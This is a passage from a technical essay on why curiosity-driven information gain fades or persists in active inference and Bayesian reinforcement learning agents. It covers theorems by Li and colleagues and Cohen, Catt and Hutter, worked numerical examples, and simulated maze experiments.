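Here ψ is the digamma function, which Friston and colleagues use to compute expected log probabilities from tallies. It grows almost like a logarithm, and for large x the difference ψ(x + 1) − ln x is about 1/(2x). Each of the K terms in the sum then contributes (aᵢ/a) × 1/(2aᵢ), or 1/(2a), and the final bracket takes one such amount away:

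Information gain ≈ (K − 1)/(2a)

For a coin with equal counts of heads and tails, the exact gain at a = 2 is 0.193 nats, and the approximation gives 0.25. At a = 20, the exact gain is 0.024 nats, and the approximation gives 0.025. The coin's bias hardly affects the gain, which is 0.0049 nats for a tally of 90 heads and 10 tails and 0.0050 for 50 of each.

The sum of 1/(2a) over successive tosses grows like half the logarithm of the number of tosses. An agent that starts with a tally of one head and one tail expects to gain 0.85 nats from ten tosses, 1.90 from a hundred, 3.04 from a thousand and 4.19 from ten thousand. Every tenfold increase in tosses adds about 1.15 nats. The agent's drive fades, but its lifetime total is unbounded, like that of the reservoir in the opening section. If the coin's bias had to be a whole percentage, there would be 101 possibilities and the total could never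 exceed ln 101, or 4.62 nats.

An active inference agent usually keeps a different set of counts for each hidden state, so its curiosity about each state fades separately. A thousand observations in the kitchen do not reduce its curiosity about the cellar unless its model connects the two.

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result from tallies to unknown functions. In their setting, the next state is a fixed function of the current state and action, plus noise of constant variance, and the agent learns that function. If the agent's initial beliefs give some weight to functions close to the true one, and its data are enough to tell the candidate functions apart, its beliefs converge on the truth and the information bonus goes to zero. The value of each state then returns to what it would be for an agent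 that cared only about reward.

Convergence can be slow. For a Gaussian process, a standard model of unknown smooth functions, Caron and his co-authors give a rate of n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d the number of input dimensions and α the smoothness of the function. At that rate, with α = 2, halving the bonus takes 8 times as much data in two dimensions and 128 times as much in ten. They derive the rate for passive or random sampling, and an agent that chooses its observations well may do better.

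### When preferences outweigh curiosity

In practice an agent may stop exploring long before its information gain reaches zero, because exploring usually means giving up some pragmatic value. Suppose each toss of the coin has 0.01 nats less pragmatic value than leaving the coin alone. Tossing has the better expected free energy as long as its information gain exceeds 0.01 nats, which for equal counts is true until a reaches about 50. By then the agent has tossed the coin 48 times and expects to have learned 1.5 nats.

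The crossing point is easy to move. If a *curiosity coefficient* β multiplies the information gain and c is the cost per trial, the crossing point is a tally of about β(K − 1)/(2c). Raising the coefficient from 1 to 10 moves it from 50 to 500. Keeping the coefficient at 1 but swapping the coin for a six-sided die moves it to 250.

If two policies are equally good on preferences, there is no crossing point, because information gain decides between them however small it becomes. Suppose the agent has to toss one of two coins and has no preference between them. One has a total tally of 20 and the other 100, both evenly split. The coin with the smaller tally scores better by 0.019 nats. An agent that always takes the best score will toss that coin about 80 times, until the tallies match, and then alternate between the two.

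Under the usual probabilistic rule at a temperature of one, an agent facing a gap of 0.019 nats picks the less familiar coin 50.5 per cent of the time. The same rule also weakens the effect of preferences. When an agent has nothing left to learn about a coin and tossing it carries a penalty of 0.01 nats, it still tosses 49.8 per cent of the time. The penalty nearly stops the tossing only at a much lower temperature; at 0.001, the agent tosses about once in 22,000 opportunities. Whether a weaker drive to explore changes behaviour therefore depends on the choice rule as much as on the information gain.

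Rare exploration can still have large effects. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores less and less often but never stops. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents like Inq that are certain to approach optimal behaviour in any computable world. Such an agent must keep trying everything. They prove that, unless the true world offers a course of action with near-maximal reward forever, any given event, including the agent's own destruction, will either happen or pass permanently out of the agent's reach. The theorem does not apply to an agent that stops exploring when the drawbacks outweigh the gain, but that agent is no longer guaranteed to eventually behave optimally.

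### A guarantee that requires enough curiosity

Stopping early has a price, since an agent that loses interest too soon may never learn the truth. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, ask how much curiosity an agent needs, and present what they call the first theoretical guarantees for agents that minimise expected free energy. Their agent chooses the action that maximises

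β × information gain − expected cost

where the cost of an outcome is never negative and measures how far it falls short of what the agent wants. Their learning theorem concerns a fixed unknown with a list of separate possibilities, and makes three assumptions:

- The initial beliefs have finite entropy H₀.
- False hypotheses predict a higher cost than the true one, by at least A on average, when the agent weights them by its beliefs.
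- The coefficient β is at least as large as the expected cost divided by the information gain, for whichever action makes that ratio smallest. Li and her co-authors call this *sufficient curiosity*.

According to the theorem, T observations reduce the expected total probability of the false hypotheses to ε if T is at least β̄H₀/(Aε), where β̄ is the largest coefficient used.

Sufficient curiosity means that at least one action has a score of zero or more. The action the agent picks therefore does too, so its expected cost is at most β times its information gain. False hypotheses contribute at least A times their total probability to this expected cost, so their total probability is at most β/A times the information gain. By the entropy limit, the information gains over all steps sum to at most H₀, so the sum of the probabilities on false hypotheses is also bounded.

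For the gas leak with 400 possible squares, β = 1 and A = 0.1, the theorem requires about 1,200 readings to guarantee that the expected error falls to 5 per cent. Li and her co-authors acknowledge that their guarantees may be conservative.

The assumption about false hypotheses is odd because it concerns costs, not how different the observations are. If every outcome has zero cost, the agent acts on curiosity alone, but A is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem also gives no guarantee if the true hypothesis has the highest cost, however easy it is to recognise.

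The sufficient curiosity condition becomes harder to meet as the agent learns. For the coin, with a cost of 0.01 nats per toss, the ratio of cost to information gain at a tally of a is a/50, so β must be at least 1 at a tally of 50 and at least 10 at a tally of 500. This is the same calculation as the crossing point in the previous section, solved for β instead of the tally. An agent whose β always meets the condition never reaches the crossing point, so it never stops tossing.

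The required coefficient stays low only if the expected cost falls along with the information gain. That can happen when the agent learns to get informative observations at no cost. But if every action has an expected cost of at least c, the agent's weighted information gain must also be at least c at every step, so the bound on the false hypotheses can never fall below c/A. Raising β does not help, because β is part of the bound.

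The proof also doesn't fully establish the theorem. The theorem states that the expected error is at most ε at step T, but in the appendix, Li and her co-authors bound only the average error over T steps. This shows that the expected error is at most ε at some step up to T, but not necessarily at T itself. Part of this gap is easy to close. When the true hypothesis generates the data, the expected probability of false hypotheses never rises from one observation to the next, so a bound on the average would also cover step T. But the entropy limit averages over the observations that the agent predicts. Converting it to an average over the observations that the true hypothesis produces can multiply the bound by one over that hypothesis's initial probability, which is a factor of 400 for the gas leak.

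### The same condition applied to regret

Li and her co-authors use sufficient curiosity again in a theorem about *regret*, the total shortfall of the agent's outcomes from the best it could have had. The agent now chooses points at which to measure an unknown function, which it models as a Gaussian process with noisy readings. The true regret must change smoothly, by at most L for each unit of change in the outcome. The agent's estimate of regret may differ from the true regret by at most B at each step. With high probability, the total regret after T steps is then at most the sum of three parts:

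- β̄ times ρ, the most information that T readings could provide about the function
- L times a slowly growing factor times the square root of Tρ
- the sum of the errors B

The parts of the bound come from the loss due to curiosity, the agent's uncertainty about the function, and its mistakes about its preferences. Li and her co-authors call the regret "bounded", but the bound grows with T. A "no-regret" result requires the bound to grow more slowly than T, so that the average regret per step tends to zero. For common smooth models, ρ grows slowly enough. The coefficient must also not grow too fast, and the errors B must shrink toward zero.

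The proof leaves sensor noise out of the spread of the next reading and counts only the agent's uncertainty about the function. Including the noise adds about 0.8 × L × the noise's standard deviation to the bound at every step. The bound then grows in proportion to T, so the average regret need not vanish.

### Four experiments

Li and her co-authors tested the theorems in two toy problems and two simulated applications, with five runs of each setting. The error bars in their plots show a fifth of a standard deviation, less than half the standard error for five runs, so small differences between curves mean little.

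The *discrete sandbox* has six possible states and four actions, only one of which clearly distinguishes the states. Beliefs converged faster when the agent initially assigned more probability to the truth (tested at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.7) and when false hypotheses had higher costs. They stalled when false hypotheses had lower costs than the truth. Of the three coefficients tested (2, 0.8 and 0.05), 0.05 was too small for reliable learning.

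In the sandbox, too, a fixed coefficient can meet the condition for only a limited number of steps. The cost is at least 0.15 times the square of the reading, which averages 0.006 from noise alone. Because the total information is at most ln 6, or 1.79 nats, the condition can hold for at most about 15 steps with a coefficient of 0.05, and about 600 with a coefficient of 2.

In the *one-dimensional bandit*, the agent looks for the highest point of a wavy curve by taking noisy readings at 200 positions. Among coefficients of 0.3, 1, 3 and 6, smaller ones led to less regret as long as they were sufficient. The agent's cost function used the true height of the best point, which gave it some help.

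Li and her co-authors also gave the agent a biased cost function, and regret rose with the size and duration of the bias. At full strength, the bias turns the cost of any reading below the best point into a reward of the same size, so the agent prefers bad readings. This also breaks the theorem's assumption that costs are never negative. The agent's preferences stay reversed for the first 34 steps when the bias decays slowly, but for only the first two when it decays quickly.

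In the *plume monitoring* task, a sensor measures a chemical plume but saturates at high concentrations, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 whenever it saturates. The agent has to locate the source among 400 grid positions, estimate the wind from 400 candidates, or identify which of six sources are active. The readings are least informative about which sources are active, so that version needed the largest coefficient. In all three versions, too much curiosity made the estimates worse. The expected cost in this task can fall close to zero because the agent can look for places where readings are informative and saturation is unlikely.

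In the *power grid* simulation, the agent chooses 40 settings for small energy sources on a five-node network, which determine cost, voltage fairness, supply to priority areas and resilience. It has to learn from pairwise comparisons how to weigh these four results. Regret levelled off only when the agent's estimate of the preferences settled down, and grew almost linearly when the estimate had a constant bias. The coefficients were 0.1, 1 and 10. Among those large enough for regret to level off, larger ones led to more regret before it did.

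These results match the direction of the theorems but do not test the sizes of the bounds. They also show that low coefficients can fail in practice, which the theorems do not establish because they give only sufficient conditions.

### When to raise the coefficient and when to lower it

Li and her co-authors give designers two pieces of advice that seem to conflict. After the learning theorem, they suggest raising the coefficient when uncertainty is high or the expected information gain is small. After the regret theorem, they recommend annealing it, which means starting high and lowering it as the agent becomes more confident. Late in learning, the information gain is small and confidence is high, so a designer could not follow both suggestions.

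The conflict arises because information gain can be small for different reasons. A weak sensor provides little information even when there is a lot to find out, and a higher coefficient then keeps the agent looking. When the agent already knows the answer, a higher coefficient only makes it collect observations it does not need. For the plume tasks, they recommend starting with a moderate coefficient, raising it only if the information gain stays small, and holding or lowering it once the estimates stop improving.

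The companion paper, *Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026), builds both suggestions into an automatic schedule. It sets the coefficient by multiplying three numbers: a typical ratio of expected cost to information gain among the available actions, the share of the initial uncertainty that remains, and a constant the designer chooses. The ratio rises when information is scarce, and the remaining share falls as the agent learns.

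Suppose a sniff of the milk costs 0.1, the designer's constant is 3, and the agent measures its uncertainty by entropy:

| Signs so far | Information gain | Coefficient needed to justify a sniff | Scheduled coefficient | Scheduled coefficient × information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.368 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.300 |
| One good | 0.146 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.141 |
| Two good | 0.021 | 4.78 | 1.36 | 0.029 |

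The coefficient rises throughout, but the weighted information gain falls. After two good signs it is less than the cost of 0.1, and the person stops sniffing. The drive can therefore fade while the coefficient rises, as long as the coefficient rises more slowly than the information gain falls. At that point the schedule no longer satisfies sufficient curiosity, so the theorems don't apply to an agent that uses it.

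In simulated monitoring tasks with 20 runs each, the scheduled coefficient was less sensitive to its settings than a fixed one. It came within 5 per cent of the best result in 44 per cent of the settings tried, compared with 20 per cent for fixed coefficients. The best fixed value was 0.1 for locating a source, 5 for deciding which of several sources to repair, and zero for sending a response team when some errors were worse than others. In these tasks the agent's other term already rewards readings that would improve its decision.

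In the repair task, by contrast, a fixed, high coefficient beat the schedule. The sources that mattered most in that task were weak and initially improbable.

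## Proofs and calculations for worlds that keep supplying uncertainty

In the proofs so far, curiosity fades because the unknown does not change, the agent's instruments do not improve, no new hypotheses are added, and one of the existing hypotheses is true. If any of these conditions fails, curiosity lasts longer, returns, or ends before the agent has found the truth.

### A world that changes

Suppose a gate is either open or closed, and every minute it switches with probability 0.1. An agent that looks at the gate sees its position without error. If the gate never switched, an undecided agent would gain 0.693 nats from its first look and nothing afterwards. Because the gate does switch, a minute after each look the agent is only 90 per cent sure that the position is the same. The entropy of that belief is

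−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats

The next look provides all of it, and the same amount is available again a minute later. The agent gains about 325 nats in a thousand minutes, and the rate never falls.

Change produces a flow of information only when it is unpredictable. A gate that switches every minute yields no information after the first look. One that switches with probability 0.01 each minute yields 0.056 nats a minute, and at probability 0.001 it yields 0.008. A world that changes rarely but unpredictably therefore leaves an agent with a small drive that does not fade.

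The longer the agent goes without looking at the gate, the more information it can gain from its next look: 0.471 nats after two minutes, 0.556 after three and 0.687 after ten. If looking has 0.5 nats less pragmatic value than doing something else, and the agent always chooses the action with the better score, it looks at the gate every third minute for as long as it runs, whereas it would look only once if the gate never switched.

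In a fixed world, the curiosity coefficient that Li and colleagues call sufficient has to rise as the information runs out. For an agent that looks at the gate every minute, with a penalty of 0.5 per look, the required coefficient stays at 0.5/0.325, or about 1.5. However, their learning theorem does not cover the gate, because it concerns an unknown that never changes.

A changing world keeps an agent curious only if the agent wants information about the part that changes. The gate's position keeps changing, but its rule, a 0.1 chance of switching, is fixed. An agent that keeps Dirichlet counts of switches and non-switches learns the rule at the usual declining rate. After a thousand minutes, the agent gains about 0.0005 nats of information about the rule from another look, and still gains about 0.325 nats about the position.

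This explains how Inq, Cohen and colleagues' agent, can lose its curiosity in a world that never stops changing. Inq's information gain measures only what it learns about which law is true, and under the law "switches with probability 0.1" each switch is just noise. Inq would lose interest in the gate, while an active inference agent that treats the gate's position as a hidden state would keep looking at it.

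The rule may drift, and designers often let an agent forget old data so that it can keep up. Suppose the agent multiplies its tallies by 0.99 before adding each new observation. Their total then levels off at 100, and the information gain about the rule never falls below about 0.005 nats. With a factor of 0.9, the total levels off at 10 and the gain at about 0.05 nats. The gain persists even if the rule never drifts, because forgetting alone renews the agent's uncertainty. Similarly, any agent with too little memory for its surroundings has to relearn what it has lost.

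### Instruments that improve

Suppose an agent measures a length. Its belief about the length is Gaussian with variance v, and its instrument adds Gaussian noise with variance σ². The reading it predicts has variance v + σ². A Gaussian with variance x has entropy ½ ln(2πex), so subtracting the entropy of the noise from the entropy of the predicted reading gives

Information gain = ½ ln(2πe(v + σ²)) − ½ ln(2πeσ²) = ½ ln(1 + v/σ²)

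This grows without limit as σ shrinks. Once the noise is small compared with the agent's uncertainty, each halving of σ adds about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In the table, v = 1 for the fixed length. The last column is for a length that drifts between readings by an unpredictable amount with variance 1, after the agent's uncertainty has reached a steady level.

| Standard deviation of the noise | One reading of a fixed length | Added by the last halving | Each reading of a drifting length |
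|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | | 0.481 |
| 0.5 | 0.805 | 0.458 | 0.881 |
| 0.25 | 1.417 | 0.612 | 1.444 |
| 0.125 | 2.087 | 0.671 | 2.095 |
| 0.0625 | 2.775 | 0.687 | 2.776 |

An agent observed with only one instrument can seem to have lost interest in a quantity, then show interest again when a better instrument appears. After a hundred readings of the fixed length with a noise of 1, another reading from the same instrument would provide 0.005 nats of information, while a single reading from an instrument with a noise of 0.01 would provide 2.30 nats.

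A better instrument adds far more information when the length drifts. Reducing the noise from 0.25 to 0.125 adds a total of 0.69 nats over a thousand readings of the fixed length, compared with 651 nats over a thousand readings of the drifting length.

In the earlier calculation with preferences over observations, each halving of the noise was worth less than the one before, but the agent already knew the true value. Here the agent is still uncertain about the length, and there is no limit to the information it can gain.

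Several things can limit information gain. A display with k possible readings provides at most ln k nats per reading, however good the sensor. A coarse question also limits the gain. For someone who only wants to know whether milk is fresh or sour, raising the accuracy of a sniff from 90 to 99 per cent adds 0.269 nats, and perfecting it adds only 0.056 more. Loss of pragmatic value can also stop the agent. With a curiosity coefficient of 1, an agent keeps refining its instrument as long as each halving of its error sacrifices less than about 0.69 nats of pragmatic value. If the loss per halving rises, as it usually does for physical instruments, the agent eventually stops. A designer who wants to limit this drive can therefore define the hidden states coarsely, which is easier than predicting what instruments the agent will find.

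### New hypotheses and infinite uncertainty

The entropy limit is useless when the initial entropy is infinite, which can happen even if the unknown is a single item from a list. Suppose the combination of a safe has 2 digits with probability ½, 4 digits with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on. Each successive length is half as likely but has twice as many digits, so each contributes at least ln 10, or 2.30 nats, to the entropy, and the sum is infinite. An agent that reads the digits one at a time gains at least 2.30 nats from each. It is certain to reach the last digit eventually, so its curiosity does run out, but the average number of digits is infinite, so its expected total information gain is infinite too.

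A world that keeps supplying uncertainty also makes plans harder to compare. A doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that when an agent maximises information over an unlimited future, the total may not converge. The remedies are to discount later information or to start from beliefs with finite entropy. For Inq, Cohen and colleagues keep the entropy finite by giving each possible world an initial probability proportional to 2^(−K(1+ε)), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the world. The small positive number ε penalises long programs slightly more than the usual 2^(−K) does.

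Inq assigns all its probabilities before it starts, whereas people usually settle on an explanation and later think of a rival they had not considered. Suppose an agent is sure of one explanation, then invents another and gives it a probability of 0.1. It now has 0.325 nats to learn, the same as a minute's worth of uncertainty about the gate. If it keeps resolving the question and inventing a new rival with probability 0.1, its curiosity can continue indefinitely in a static world.

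How long it continues depends on how much probability the agent gives to new hypotheses. If these receive probabilities of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the agent settles each question before raising the next, together they add about 2.5 nats of uncertainty. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit. An agent can therefore invent infinitely many hypotheses and still have a finite amount to learn, if the probabilities it gives them shrink quickly enough.

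Published active inference agents with a reward for model information do not yet raise this problem. The three-ball agent of Friston and colleagues compares candidate models using *Bayesian model reduction*, a fast method that starts with one full model and evaluates simpler versions with different priors. It can rule out explanations but cannot add any that the full model lacks. Friston and colleagues limit the candidates to rules with certain symmetries, and they describe the result as a partial solution to discovering the rules of an unfamiliar game. An agent that could also enlarge its full model would have no limit on model information unless its designer imposed one.

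### When the truth is not on the list

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time or that it does so 40 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The agent never settles on either hypothesis. It becomes nearly certain of one, returns to even odds, and then becomes nearly certain of the other.

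The expected information gain from a toss is 0.020 nats at even odds and close to zero when the agent is nearly certain. In 10,000 tosses the agent returns to even odds about 80 times on average. The expected gains at those moments alone add up to 1.6 nats, more than twice the 0.693 nats it had to learn at the start. The entropy limit still holds because it averages over the observations that the agent predicts, and the agent does not expect the evidence to keep reversing under either hypothesis. The gaps between returns tend to grow, so the agent is curious less and less of the time, but its curiosity always comes back.

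If tossing the coin has 0.005 nats less pragmatic value than leaving it alone, the agent no longer stays in doubt forever. It stops tossing as soon as heads or tails leads by seven, which takes 49 tosses on average. It is then 94 per cent sure of a bias that the coin does not have, and it has no reason to toss again.

An agent can also become certain of a false hypothesis. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time or 90 per cent of the time, when the coin is actually fair. The evidence favours the first because 60 per cent is closer to the true rate. As the agent becomes certain of it, its information gain falls to zero, but its predictions stay wrong. On average, it incurs 0.020 nats more surprise per toss than an agent that knows the coin is fair, an excess of about 204 nats after 10,000 tosses.

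If the true hypothesis is on the agent's list, the excess surprise never exceeds −ln w, where w is the probability the agent initially gave that hypothesis. For an initial probability of one in a thousand, the limit is 6.9 nats. The limit holds because the agent's overall prediction gives any sequence of observations at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. An agent whose excess surprise keeps rising has a wrong model, even if its information gain has vanished. Information gain cannot reveal this because it measures only how far the agent expects to move between the hypotheses it has. To tell whether an agent has stopped exploring because it has finished learning, a designer would also have to check its predictions.

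### Agents that want only knowledge

Theorists have studied agents with no goal except learning. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes one that needs neither rewards nor a teacher and tries only to explore its world as well as possible. Like AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent for maximising reward, it considers every computable world. No computer could run either agent exactly.

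There are two main versions. Write w(ν) for the probability the agent gives to a possible world ν, and ξ for the prediction it gets by averaging over all the worlds, weighted by w. Up to some horizon, the agents maximise:

Entropy-seeking value = average of −ln ξ(future observations)

Information-seeking value = sum over ν of w(ν) × divergence of ν's predictions from ξ

One agent seeks the entropy of what it expects to see, and the other seeks the expected information gain about which world is true. These quantities differ by the noise that would remain if the agent knew the true world. Deterministic worlds have no noise, so the two agents behave identically. In noisy worlds, the entropy-seeker gets 0.693 nats from every toss of a coin it knows to be fair, so it may toss coins forever.

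Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter introduced the information-seeking version in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) to deal with noise. They show that it does not count noise as information, that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it avoids actions leading to traps it could never leave.

Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that both versions approach the best achievable value for their own objective in every deterministic computable world. They also show that the entropy-seeker's choices can depend on how it accounts for observations that never arrive. In one example, an action reveals which of two worlds is true, but the agent receives an observation only 10 per cent of the time; otherwise the world ends. Another action reveals nothing and produces an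 observation half the time. If the agent counts only the observations that arrive, the informative action scores 0.432 bits and the useless one 0.5, so the agent chooses the useless one. Rescaling the predictions to sum to one corrects the error.

An active inference agent with no preferences among observations resembles the information-seeker, because its expected free energy is then a constant minus the information gain. But the standard active inference planner does not plan how to respond to what it discovers, whereas the information-seeker does. The active inference agent also values information about the present situation, while the information-seeker values only information about which world is true, and so would eventually stop seeking information from the gate.

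Preferences make a larger difference, because an agent with them may leave a question unanswered forever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a "dogmatic prior", under which an agent follows a fixed routine because it believes that any deviation leads to zero reward from then on. Following the routine never tests this belief, so the agent keeps it. The thesis proves that such a prior exists for any computable routine, and that a reward maximiser follows the routine as long as it expects more than some small reward from doing so.

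Suppose the agent gives the threat a probability of 0.9. A single deviation would settle the matter and provide up to 0.325 nats of expected information gain, which is enough to attract an agent that wants only knowledge. If an active inference agent's preferences make the threatened outcome 5 nats worse than the alternatives, deviating is 4.5 nats worse in expectation, and the agent never tries it. The 0.325 nats remain available, so the agent would deviate if its preferences were weak enough or its curiosity coefficient high enough.

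The information-seeker avoids traps only while there is something else to learn, because a trapped agent cannot learn it. Suppose the agent believes that a cellar door will lock permanently behind it with probability 0.9, leaving it in the dark, and that the rest of the house offers 10 nats. Finding out whether the door locks yields an expected 0.325 nats. Going through the door first therefore yields an expected total of 0.325 + 0.1 × 10, or about 1.3 nats, while going through it last yields about 10.3. So the agent explores the house first. The door is then the only thing left to learn about, and an agent with no preference for staying free goes through it.

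### Exploring for ever, traps included

Many designers want an agent that also collects reward and explores only as much as it needs to. Lattimore and Hutter, in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), define two standards for this. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable world, the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable from its current situation shrinks to zero. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap shrinks to zero on average over time, which allows occasional lapses. Both standards ignore opportunities the agent has already destroyed, so an agent that falls into a pit counts as optimal if it then does as well as any agent could in the pit.

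BayesExp, an agent designed by Lattimore, meets the weak standard by combining AIXI with an information-seeker. It explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that falls towards zero over time. With a threshold of 1/√t nats at step t and a lookahead of one toss, it would toss the coin of unknown bias from the previous section about 50 times by step 10,000 and 500 times by step 1,000,000. An active inference agent with a penalty of 0.01 nats per toss would stop permanently after about 50 tosses, because its penalty does not fall.

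Inq meets the strong standard, provided it does not become more and more far-sighted. It considers exploratory expeditions of every length, and at each step its chance of following a given m-step expedition is at most 1/(m²(m + 1)). The agent decides afresh at every step, so its chance of completing a particular three-step expedition is at most (1/36)³, or about 1 in 47,000. Cohen and colleagues include this restraint because an agent that had to complete every long expedition would keep losing large amounts of reward.

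An agent with a finite amount to learn can explore infinitely often. Suppose the chance of exploring is proportional to the information left to gain, and each exploration halves what is left. If the chance starts at 0.1 per step, the average wait is 10 steps for the first exploration, 20 for the second and 40 for the third. The agent explores about 10 times in its first 10,000 steps and about 20 times in its first 10 million. Over an infinite run, the total information it gains is twice the gain from the first exploration.

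The previous section's result about traps, that the agent either is destroyed or becomes permanently unable to reach destruction, follows from infinite exploration. Cohen and colleagues first prove that asymptotic optimality requires such exploration. Suppose an agent tries some action, such as jumping off a roof, exactly n times. Another computable world matches the true one up to that point, but in it the next jump brings maximal reward forever. The agent has had the same experience in both worlds, so it also stops jumping in the other one, misses the reward, and is not asymptotically optimal there. To be asymptotically optimal in every computable world, it has to keep trying every action for which suitable occasions keep recurring.

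The second stage calculates the agent's chance of survival. If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 459 attempts is below 1 per cent, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. The agent can avoid this only if such opportunities stop recurring. Cohen and his co-authors call that outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can no longer reach anything dangerous has lost most of its abilities. The weak standard leads to almost the same conclusion. The argument assumes the agent must succeed in every computable world, so it doesn't apply if a designer can rule out worlds where jumping is eventually rewarded.

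A reward maximiser can avoid this fate by giving up. In an example from Cohen and his co-authors, one button always pays 0.5. Another has an even chance of never paying, and otherwise pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second button once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for leaving it alone. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the button will never pay rises to 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.455. The agent then gives up, and doesn't find out if the button starts to pay at step 200. Cohen and his co-authors consider this reasonable, given the dangers of the alternative.

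An active inference agent that always picks the action with the best score also stops exploring if exploring carries a fixed penalty. Under the usual probabilistic rule, as in the previous section, it still explores occasionally when it has nothing left to learn. Suppose the agent chooses once a minute whether to enter a trap, at a temperature of one. If entering scores 10 nats worse than staying out, the agent enters after about 15 days on average. If entering scores 30 nats worse, the average wait is about 20 million years. In this case, the agent's safety depends on the strength of its preferences relative to the temperature, and the fading of its curiosity makes no difference.

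Cohen and his co-authors propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. The more information Mentee expects from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. They prove that its chance of deferring falls to zero and that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. The proof assumes that Mentee starts with finite entropy about both the world and the mentor's behaviour, and that its hypotheses include the truth about both. In a simple simulated world with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. Unlike those agents, Mentee isn't guaranteed to eventually find the best behaviour, and its exploration is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

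## Simulations with small, hand-built models

The proofs show when curiosity has to fade, but not how an agent behaves before then. Researchers study that behaviour using tasks small enough to write out in full, such as a maze with four places or a table with three balls. They build the agent's model by hand and choose the agent's preferences, memory capacity and initial knowledge. Some of the reported behaviour results from those choices.

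### Three agents in a T-shaped maze

In *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) put a simulated mouse at the centre of a T-shaped maze. Cheese is in either the left or the right arm, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. The mouse makes two moves per trial, and once it enters the left or right arm it cannot leave. The correct arm gives a reward 98 per cent of the time. The mouse has a log preference of 6 for finding the cheese, −6 for missing it and 0 for everything else.

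Three agents used this model and differed only in what they optimised:

| What the agent optimises | Before it sees the cue | Once it has seen the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy | Goes to the cue | Fetches the cheese |
| Information gain only | Goes to the cue | Stays there or returns to the centre |
| Expected utility only | Stays at the centre or goes to the cue, with equal probability | Fetches the cheese |

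The information-seeking agent gains 0.693 nats from the cue, and nothing else in the maze can then teach it anything. Its drive to seek information therefore disappears within a trial, and Sajid and her co-authors remark that the agent "gets bored".

The active inference agent's drive to gain information returned at the start of every trial. The agent went to the cue in all 50 trials, although the cheese changed arms only four times. Sajid and her co-authors had prevented it from carrying anything over between trials, and they say that an agent without uncertainty would skip the cue. Memory alone would probably have been enough to make the agent skip it. An agent that knew how often the cheese moved and remembered where it last was would be about 92 per cent sure of its location, so the cue would provide only 0.28 nats of information. Going straight to the remembered arm would bring an expected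 9.6 nats of preference over two moves, compared with about 5.8 for going to the cue first.

The comparison also understates what an expected-utility agent can do. As in the opening section's gambling game, an agent that planned to act on the cue would visit it for the reward, which here has an expected value of 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 6, or 5.76. The expected-utility agent in the simulation did not plan that way, so it valued the cue and the centre equally. Under the stated preferences, going straight into an arm also has an expected utility of zero, so expected utility alone does not explain why this agent never did so.

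### Unknown odds and changing contexts

In *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019) let their agents learn from one trial to the next, which separates parameter information gain from state information gain. In their version of the maze, a rat chooses between a safe arm with a small reward and a risky arm with a large reward or nothing. The log preferences are 2 for the small reward, 4 for the large one and −2 for nothing. The rat does not know the odds in the risky arm and starts with a tally of only 0.25 for each outcome.

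When the true odds of the large reward were even, the risky arm averaged 1 and the safe arm 2. The rat mostly took the risky arm for about ten trials and then settled on the safe one. When the large reward came 75 per cent of the time, the risky arm averaged 2.5, and the rat kept choosing it. Curiosity about the odds faded in both cases, but an observer who saw only the second might think the rat was still exploring.

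Schwartenbeck and his co-authors then removed the reward for parameter learning. With the odds at 75 per cent, a rat that chose precisely never found out that the risky arm was better, while one that chose more randomly did but developed only a weak preference for that arm.

In another version, the risky arm paid off either 75 or 25 per cent of the time, and a cue revealed which. When this rate changed at random between trials, the rat checked the cue on nearly every trial. When the rate stayed the same, the rat checked the cue for about the first third of the 32 trials and then went directly to the risky arm. The gate in the previous section showed the same pattern.

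Neither kind of curiosity could replace the other. An agent that learned parameters but did not seek information about the current state did poorly when the context kept changing. An agent that sought clear observations but did not value learning parameters always took the safe arm, because the risky arm's outcomes were noisy. It therefore never learned the risky arm's odds, even when that arm gave a reward 85 per cent of the time.

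Schwartenbeck and his co-authors also compare the model with animals. Pigeons, on average, preferred two pellets with an advance signal of the reward's size to three pellets without one, although the signal did not help them get more food. That fits an agent that values information for its own sake, though the researchers note that the animals may just enjoy anticipating a reward. The model fits a result from monkeys less well, because their preference for advance information grew with the size of the reward, whereas adding information gain to preferences predicts that it should stay constant. The simulation matched the monkeys only after the researchers made the simulated agent's choices less random for larger rewards.

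### Planning over future beliefs

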